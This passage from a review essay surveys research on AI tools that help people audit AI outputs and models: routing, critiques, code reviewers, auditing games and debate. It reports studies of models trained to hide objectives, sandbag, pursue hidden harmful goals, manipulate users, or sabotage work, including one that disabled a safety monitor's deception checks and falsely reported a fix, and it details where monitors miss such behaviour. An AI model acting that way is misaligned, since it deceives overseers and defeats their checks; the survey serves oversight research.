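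A later round suggests that much of the gain came from practice. The same raters had by then done a good deal of fact-checking, and their unassisted individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sending them the doubtful sentences gave an accuracy of 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with search results and quotations. Practice alone had recovered about half of the two-point gain, and the evidence no longer made a measurable difference.

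On the doubtful sentences, the fullest display now made practised individuals less accurate. They were right 74.1% of the time unassisted but only 70.0% when they saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Better raters have more to lose from copying the AI. Suppose that people copy it on a random 30% of items. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so a rater who would have been right 74.1% of the time loses about four percentage points, which matches the observed drop. A beginner who would have been right 67.3% of the time loses only about two, which any useful information in the display can more easily offset.

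Access to search may explain why evidence helped much more in some experiments than in others. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the comparison group saw only the claim, and adding passages raised accuracy by 14 points. The unassisted raters at Google DeepMind could search the web, and quotations raised the accuracy of the less practised ones by six points. Once raters had practice as well as search, the gain disappeared. This would fit if the assistant mainly found passages that a skilled person could find alone. In that case, showing passages could still help experienced auditors when the material is too long or too technical for them to search well.

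These rounds were not a controlled test of practice, because people chose whether to come back, they could take part in more than one later condition, and some had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks in between. Still, an organisation that tests an assistant on new auditors should not assume the result will hold a few months later.

### Why routing worked on one task and barely on others

Xu and colleagues tried routing on a much wider range of work and found almost no benefit. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including long stories, graduate-level science questions and transcripts in which an AI may have been deceiving someone. They then removed 300 factual questions on which GPT-5-mini was almost always right. They used some of the remaining items to set the thresholds and tested routing on the other 952.

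The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items and human majorities on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four items. The researchers estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the results can't rule out either a slightly larger benefit or no benefit.

The product that explains the gain at Google DeepMind also explains why the gain here was so small. Sending doubtful items to people helps only if people are better at those items than the AI is. On 122 test items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, human majorities were right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Most questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Across the dataset, only 8.9% of items were ones that people got right and the AI got wrong (the opportunity, Ω). A perfect router could therefore have reached about 78%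 accuracy, but a real router has to identify those items without knowing the correct answers.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where its errors were, above all on the three sets of transcripts about deception. If confidence were informative, the AI would usually be more confident about an item it judged correctly than about one it judged wrongly. On the deception items this was true only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing confidence, including agreement between repeated runs, and none did appreciably better. Recalibrating could not help, because it changes the scores without adding information about which verdicts are right.

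For auditing, this failure is more serious than a weak result on science questions, because a router that relies on confidence will leave a deceptive transcript with the AI whenever the AI is confidently wrong about it. In one dataset, where an AI agent may be pursuing a hidden harmful goal alongside its assigned task, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time while highly confident.

Routing items by their content may work better. In transcripts where an AI tutor was secretly trying to manipulate a user, people caught social tricks that GPT-5-mini missed, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as learning materials. In the transcripts of agents with hidden goals, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, while GPT-5-mini caught small departures from instructions,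 such as a wrong amount in an allocation. A router could send social manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI. But Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the cases where people and GPT-5-mini disagreed afterwards, and have not tested such a router on new transcripts.

They did test whether assistance could make people more accurate on the low-confidence items. As described earlier, showing people the AI's two likeliest answers raised individual accuracy by about ten points, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. The accuracy of majority votes rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. People followed the AI 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

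Suggestions seem to have helped when they were easy to check. In a long story, people could use a proposed answer to find the relevant passage and confirm the answer there. On tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, people used the suggestion to avoid the work. On 15 items where both suggestions were wrong, most unassisted people found the right answer but most assisted people did not. On another 18 such items, most assisted people still found the right answer.

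People also ignored good suggestions. On 20 items, the majority chose a wrong answer even though the right one was on the screen. Sometimes they had already formed a firm opinion from reading the text, and sometimes they favoured the first answer on the list when the second was right.

### When splitting a task loses the question

Xu and colleagues also tried giving people only part of each task. GPT-5-mini divided an item into subtasks and answered each one with a confidence score. People had to answer the subtasks with scores below 0.8 and could comment on the others. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. Items had about nine subtasks on average, and people had to answer fewer than two of them.

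Splitting the task suited questions made up of separate facts. For instance, a person can identify a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events by looking up each event and then the post. On 20 such questions, splitting the task gave 55% accuracy, compared with 45% for the majority answer of unassisted people and 30% for the AI alone. Results on long stories also improved, but people supplied almost none of those answers, so the gain must have come mostly from the AI working through the story in steps.

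Splitting the task produced no correct answers on the deception transcripts. There were only 17 of these, but unassisted majorities had got nine right and the AI alone 14. The question was whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious, yes or no, so random guessing would have got about half right. A score of zero suggests that the final answers did not address the question.

This happened because the subtasks covered the topic of each transcript, and none dealt with whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten subtasks on topics like weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. That transcript became 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and GPT-5-mini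 answered all of them with high confidence, leaving nothing for a person to do.

The confidence threshold made the problem worse. Questions about weeds are easy, so GPT-5-mini was rightly confident in its answers and passed very little to people. In the transcripts of agents with hidden goals, only 2.3% of subtasks went to a person. The audit could fail even if every answer was correct, because the person never judged the behaviour as a whole.

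Splitting the task reduced accuracy from 50% to 8% on a set of 12 graduate-level science questions. On some of these questions, GPT-5-mini was confident about every subtask, requested no human input and still reached the wrong answer. The step that combined the answers had no way to catch the mistake.

The researchers suggest having the model write subtasks about the behaviour, such as checking whether an assistant's actions in one part of a conversation match its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole transcript with suspicious passages highlighted. Highlighting seems safer, since the auditor keeps the original question and can look beyond the highlights. With subtasks, the auditor still depends on the model to write the right ones.

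Using subtasks doesn't always fail this badly. In a study by Shi and colleagues, a different way of using them slightly raised overall accuracy, but it also led people to correct the AI's errors less often.

### Arguments for and against each option

An assistant can also set out the case for and against several answers without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a legal task. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and users have to explain why it is illegal. The researchers built a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. They asked 450 people in Germany to report the illegal posts under the right legal provision, such as incitement to hatred or incitement to crime.

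A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one recommended provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For each assisted participant, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the first display recommended the wrong provision and the second gave that provision the strongest supporting arguments, so both displays pushed people toward the same mistake.

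When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments chose the right provision, compared with 46% of those who saw a recommendation. The difference was largest when the AI's choice was plausible but slightly off, the kind of error an auditor would find hardest to notice. When the AI was right, people who saw arguments did worse, at 82.0% compared with 86.7%, although that gap could be due to chance. They also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

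Which display gives better average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of posts it gets right, the two displays give:

recommendation: 86.7*p* + 46(1 − *p*)

arguments: 82*p* + 74(1 − *p*)

These are equal when *p* is about 0.86. With a more accurate AI, showing the recommendation would do better on average, but an organisation that chose its display for that reason would lose much of the human check.

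The experiment does not establish that arguments are better than no help. Sekwenz and colleagues report no accuracy figure for unassisted people choosing a provision, so the 74% accuracy could be higher or lower than what people would have achieved alone. People who saw arguments also wrote no better explanations than the other groups. When the AI had picked too broad a provision, 92% of them chose a severe penalty such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those who saw a recommendation. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that arguments led to more proportionate decisions.

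Results on factual claims look less favourable. Si and colleagues found that arguments for both sides worked no better than plain passages, and the two opposing fact-checks at Google DeepMind neither helped nor hurt. The results differ partly because the studies used different comparisons. Compared with a one-sided explanation, Si and colleagues' two-sided arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the AI was wrong, not far from the improvement in the legal experiment. But when the AI was right, they lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%, a much larger drop than in the legal experiment.

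The tasks may explain that drawback. A person reporting a post can read it and judge whether it fits the argument for a given provision, but a person checking a fact often can't test an argument this way. One false claim in the experiment by Si and colleagues was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The AI's argument against the claim correctly put him fifth, but its argument in favour only repeated that he was third, and some readers believed it. Both statements sounded confident, and readers had no source to check which was true.

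## AI that points out flaws, and AI tools for auditing models

An assistant can also write a critique that says what is wrong with an output. This helps because checking a reported fault is often much easier than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with that name. An AI critic objected that a folder with a similar name would pass the same check. A reader could easily miss this flaw, but after reading the critique, they can see in seconds that "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir".

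The audited system produces an output, an AI assistant writes a critique of it, and a human auditor checks each objection before giving a verdict. If the critique contains invented faults, the auditor wastes time on them or rejects sound work. If it is full of trivial faults, the auditor may run out of patience before reaching an important one. If it omits a serious fault, the auditor may take the short list as a sign that the work is sound. Omissions are the hardest of these problems to fix, because a critique only makes it easier to check the faults it mentions.

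### What a model detects and what it writes

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model on human-written examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. People then listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. Those with critiques listed about 50% more flaws.

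To check whether that increase came from people accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers had some people write summaries with a hidden flaw and record what it was. Other people found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted objections valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra objections were about as good as the rest.

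The critiques also made people stricter, whereas assisted raters in the study by Shi and colleagues approved more of the unsafe robot plans. When the same model wrote both the summary and the critiques, the average rating fell from 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9. A copy of the audited system can therefore be useful, at least when it hasn't been trained to protect its own work. The task was easy, though, since people needed at most about ten minutes to check a summary. Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit may not carry over to harder work.

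They also asked whether a model can detect a flaw without writing it down. Their model could give each answer a score for how likely it was to contain a flaw, and it could write a critique of the answer. The researchers generated two answers to each question and selected one in two ways. One method used the model's score. The other used its critiques, and rejected an answer if a critique raised an objection that a person judged valid and severe. They then compared the selected answers:

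gap = quality of answers selected by score − quality of answers selected by critique

A positive gap means the score contains information about quality that the critiques lack. The gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. As the models got larger, the gap for summaries stayed about the same.

A positive gap does not prove that the model is failing to report a specific flaw it has detected. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a careless author's writing style and predict that the summary is poor without identifying any flaw in it. This is still a problem for the auditor, because the model can have a signal that an output is bad and give the auditor nothing to verify. Showing the auditor the model's score would pass on that signal, but people handle verdicts without evidence badly.

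### Training a critic on planted bugs

Training a critic with human feedback is difficult because the raters may not notice what a critique leaves out. To avoid this problem, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

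Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code: three by AI models and the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it reported invented or trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the second model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

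CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include false or trivial ones. CriticGPT handles this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

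*r* + *λn*

where *r* is the predicted rating, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a weight set by the developer. A higher *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help human raters most.

Contractors also wrote reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. These reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own reviews, which contained more invented or trivial faults. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they acted mainly as a filter, which can remove false alarms but can't find bugs that CriticGPT missed.

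Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly for non-coding tasks, that one rater had marked as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped raters find flaws, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers and its critiques may have swayed the raters. Still, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI would otherwise have trained on.

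The code in these experiments was short, and the planted bugs were unlike the errors models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that span many parts of a program, which may be hard to explain in a comment on one passage.

### AI reviewers in daily use

AI companies now use critics of this kind routinely. Microsoft (2025) described an AI reviewer that automatically joins the human reviewers on each proposed code change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviews every proposed change at OpenAI. This reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code, which in the paper's tests helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the change.

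Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs to keep false alarms down, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They describe the value of reporting a possible bug with a formula, which in simpler notation is:

value = *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

Here *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* is the time a correct finding saves, *V* is the time it takes to check and *F* is the further time lost if it is a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A finding with a 30% chance of being right is not worth reporting if it would save one hour, since its value is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes. If it would save ten hours, its value is 156 minutes. A reviewer that hides everything below a fixed level of confidence would therefore drop some of the findings an auditor most needs to see.

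Code authors change their code after 52.7% of the comments that OpenAI's reviewer leaves. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of review tools on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that developers acted on 60% of valid human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. The least experienced developers acted on AI comments five times as often as the most experienced. They may have had more to learn from the comments or been less able to tell which ones to ignore.

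*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a figure from the company Beko, where people resolved 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, but points out that someone can close a comment without fixing the fault. A high rate can also come from easy, unimportant suggestions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which reviews of AI-written changes focused more on style than on deeper concerns. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists problems that include AI reviews that missed important issues and incorrect feedback that ignored relevant code outside the change.

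None of these rates includes faults everybody missed. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer approved changes at OpenAI now need bug fixes later, which is the right kind of evidence, but they give no figure. They also tested how many known issues the reviewer could find. Those issues came from human-confirmed comments by an earlier AI reviewer, so the test leaves out any fault the earlier reviewer missed.

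This matters more when the same model writes and reviews the code, as OpenAI's does. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that oversight is not getting much weaker. But a bug that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing produces no comment, so it does not affect either rate. In the test on known issues, the reviewer also found fewer of the issues in Codex's code than of those in human code. The reviewer leaves no comments for the engineer on the other 64% of Codex's changes, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

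### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

An auditor checking a whole model, rather than a single output, has to work out which situations to test, because the model may behave badly only in some of them. Researchers test this skill with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its training rewarded answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams found the objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), however, auditors could not reliably identify models that concealed their abilities during tests.

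Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that plays the same game as Marks's human teams. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings. In one investigation, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to the agent's successes.

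A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Three of the four human teams succeeded, which is a higher rate, but four teams are too few for a firm comparison. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the agent may do worse on other models.

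Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They built 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. When it could only chat with the model, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With its best tool, which had another AI write a varied set of texts for the audited model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%.

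Interpretability tools helped on some models and hurt on others. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, a tool that breaks the model's activations into recognisable concepts raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16. But on the hardest type of model to audit, no tool improved the overall success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool that works on one kind of model may therefore not work on another.

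Giving the agent another AI's findings made it slightly worse overall. Petri, an automated auditing tool, held many probing conversations with each model and supplied summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre ones. Agents with these summaries succeeded 30.9% of the time. They identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without the summaries, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. They also questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' code-review experiment similarly stayed close to the code that the AI had flagged.

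The agents also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this correctly, but the agents mistook it for a tendency to flatter and agree with the user.

Sheshadri and colleagues let an agent submit ten guesses and counted the attempt as successful if any of them was right. In a real audit, a person would still have to test all ten without knowing whether any was correct.

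### What the human reader adds

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, show what a person can add to an automated audit. At Anthropic, they trained three models to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of these models disabled its checks for deception and then reported that it had fixed the problem. An automated agent tested the three models and two ordinary ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who also reviews Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

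He classified all five correctly. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent's summaries of individual transcripts had almost always identified the sabotage, but these findings were lost when it combined them into an overall report. For example, if 20 of 2,000 transcripts show sabotage and score 10 while the rest score 3, the average rises only from 3 to 3.07. The ordinary models also misbehaved in various ways, which made such a small difference even harder to see.

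The researcher found the missing evidence by reading the transcripts that the agent had scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour. He could not have read them all in two hours, which would have allowed less than four seconds for each. He made his own judgement from what the models had done, using evidence that the agent had collected but failed to use. This may be why he improved on the agent's conclusions, while the contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments did not find more than CriticGPT.

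In this test, one expert audited five models, with no comparison group working without the agent, so it does not measure how much the agent helped. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did. Reading the most suspicious transcripts will not expose a model that behaves well throughout the audit. Anthropic's earlier red-teaming agent, which looks for many kinds of bad behaviour at once, uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours, but here too a person had to review the many potentially concerning transcripts it produced.

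### A randomised trial of assisted checking

Much better evidence on how much AI helps human auditors comes from the checking of published research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further tests of its conclusions. This is close to what an auditor of AI-written research would have to do, although the papers were not written by AI.

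Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. People in the AI-led teams could not read the paper, code or data and had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance, so these teams are a rough test of the AI alone.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
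| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found less than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as the human-only teams. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006), although its size is less certain. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, estimated the difference at 0.7 errors per team. The AI-assisted teams found more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

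People with ChatGPT did better than the AI-led teams but worse than people alone at the most important part of the job. This is surprising because in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people who were better than the AI at a task generally did better still when they worked with it.

The trial does not establish why assistance hurt. In later discussion groups, people from AI-assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files, while keeping control of the analysis. They also felt it had sped up their work, but the time they took to reproduce the results did not clearly differ from that of the human-only teams. Reading prompts and answers may have taken time that the other teams spent reading the code.

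The teams used the ChatGPT models available in 2024, which were general-purpose assistants not specially trained as critics. Today's agents can reproduce many published results with little help, so the 37% figure is out of date. The drop in major errors found may be out of date too, but a better assistant would not necessarily prevent it if people examine the original work less closely. Human-only teams using the statistics program Stata found more major errors than any other group, so AI assistance may do less harm for people who use other programs.

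The AI-assisted teams did poorly because they missed real errors. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that they also reported more false ones than the human-only teams.

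## Two AI systems arguing before a human judge

When an AI critic lists faults in an output, the auditor has to work out alone which objections are sound. In a debate, a second AI responds to those objections. In the procedure Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person who knows less than either of them picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning, so each gains by exposing errors in the other's case. After training, the developer can use the system's answers without holding a debate every time.

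Suppose the question is why Mara, a character in a long story, left a ship before it sailed. The judge has not read the story, but software checks that every sentence the debaters quote appears in it. One debater argues that Mara feared the weather, and quotes a line in which she looks at the black sky and walks down the gangway. Its opponent argues that she had discovered a fraud, and quotes an earlier line in which she opens a crate marked "grain" and finds sand. The first debater replies that she could have found the sand and still feared the storm. The opponent then quotes a letter she wrote that evening: "I would have sailed through any storm with an honest captain." The judge can pick the right answer after reading only three sentences of the story.

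With only the first debater, the judge would have seen one genuine quotation and a plausible reading of it. The software check also matters because, as Irving and colleagues point out, debate works only if the debaters cannot lie about what they reveal. Otherwise, two systems could argue forever about whether a hidden coin landed heads.

### Why the honest side might win

Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they draw on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that can do only quick calculations. If an AI supplies an answer, the program can handle more questions than it could alone because it only has to check the answer, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. If another AI can object to the answer, the range of questions appears to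 grow again, and each further reply extends it. With enough replies, the program can judge any problem in PSPACE, a very large class containing everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a trillion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in two and gives new counts. After about 40 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime instead of having to count all the primes.

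In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues had two AI debaters choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show a simple AI judge. As with the verified quotations, the debaters could select evidence but not fake it. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The theoretical result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, the opponent must be able to count the primes itself to know which half contains the wrong count. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the separate objection that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in facts it has learned about the world.

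### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters was cross-examination, which saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and lets the opponent question that copy later. The copy doesn't know how the debate has developed, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. UK AISI notes that human trials can't fully reproduce this, because nobody can copy a person's state of mind.

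Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a few wrong steps that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

A huge number of the kind used in encryption illustrates the problem. A quick test proves that the number has smaller prime factors, but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some value *X* and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false. But if it could reliably tell which, it could find the factors, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

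Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that its own proof is much simpler. But in their physics debates, they could not find a reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. A debater builds an obfuscated argument by picking a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, it is either defending something true or has accumulated several false claims that it can use as premises without knowing which ones are false.

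Spot checks don't help the judge much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, the judge can't tell the argument from a sound one, because in both cases one debater insists there is an error somewhere and the other denies it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them. For example, an expert may be justifiably confident because of long experience, but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

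### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a procedure in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives its own probability for the claim in question.
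2. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims that would together settle it.
3. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
4. The prover picks one whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

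*s*(*h* − *p*)

where *h* is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if false, *p* is the estimator's probability, and *s* is +1 if the prover called that probability too low and −1 if it called it too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the prover can earn rewards by catching inconsistencies between the estimator's probability for a claim and its probabilities for the parts.

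Suppose the prover offers four claims that a person could judge directly. One is false, but neither AI knows which, so the estimator gives each a probability of 0.75. If the prover picks one and says 0.75 is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so on average it gains nothing. In ordinary debate, an opponent guessing which claim to attack would pick a true one three times out of four.

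An honest prover also needs a fair chance of winning, and for this Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that its argument is stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then the conclusion must satisfy

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*

for some modest number *ρ*. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If 60 out of 90 studies do, then 15 of those 60 could be wrong before the majority disappeared. This argument is stable, with *ρ* = 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, *ρ* is 1,000, and tiny doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

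If the prover has no stable argument, the procedure tends to reject its answer even when the answer is correct. For an auditor, that is usually better than approving a wrong answer, but it would make the procedure useless for some sound work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts of an argument with software and using the procedure for less exact claims. The estimator also needs more computing power as the number of smaller claims grows. In their proof, the upper limit on that computing power rises roughly eightfold for each extra claim in a round.

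An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which invalidated its main theorem, but the current version corrects this. The corrected theorem shows that suitable training would reward the prover for answering correctly on most questions. It still does not guarantee that a judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate, which is a serious limitation for someone auditing a single important output.

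UK AISI describes the procedure as untested and asks researchers to try it with human participants. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it without people. They used small language models on questions about long texts and had larger models judge the final claims. Training failed, with the estimator's accuracy staying around 60%. In one sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. But their models had between one and eight billion parameters and could barely do the task, so the failure is weak evidence about what capable models would do. The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments.

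### Trials with human judges

Early trials of ordinary debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long passage to write a convincing argument for a right answer and another for a wrong one. Other people, who had not read the full passage, then tried to choose the right answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short extracts chosen by a person did. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without any arguments.

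The judges in those trials could skim the passage for a limited time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the passage from their judges completely, but debaters could read it and quote it to the judge. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after "consultancy", in which a single advocate argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. The advocate defended the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in consultancies between people arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence.

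Debate's ten-point advantage probably comes largely from having an opponent who can quote what an advocate leaves out. It can't come just from giving the judge some of the text, because the lone advocate could also quote the passage.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and again hid the text from the judge. Debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This is encouraging because more persuasive debaters could have misled judges more often. Greater skill apparently helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one in this setting, where the text was hidden and the evidence could be verified.

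Many audits offer no such text, and the auditor may already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and found that they judged more accurately with debate than with a single advocate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither with a private text to quote from, then argued for the opposing statements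 in three short turns each.

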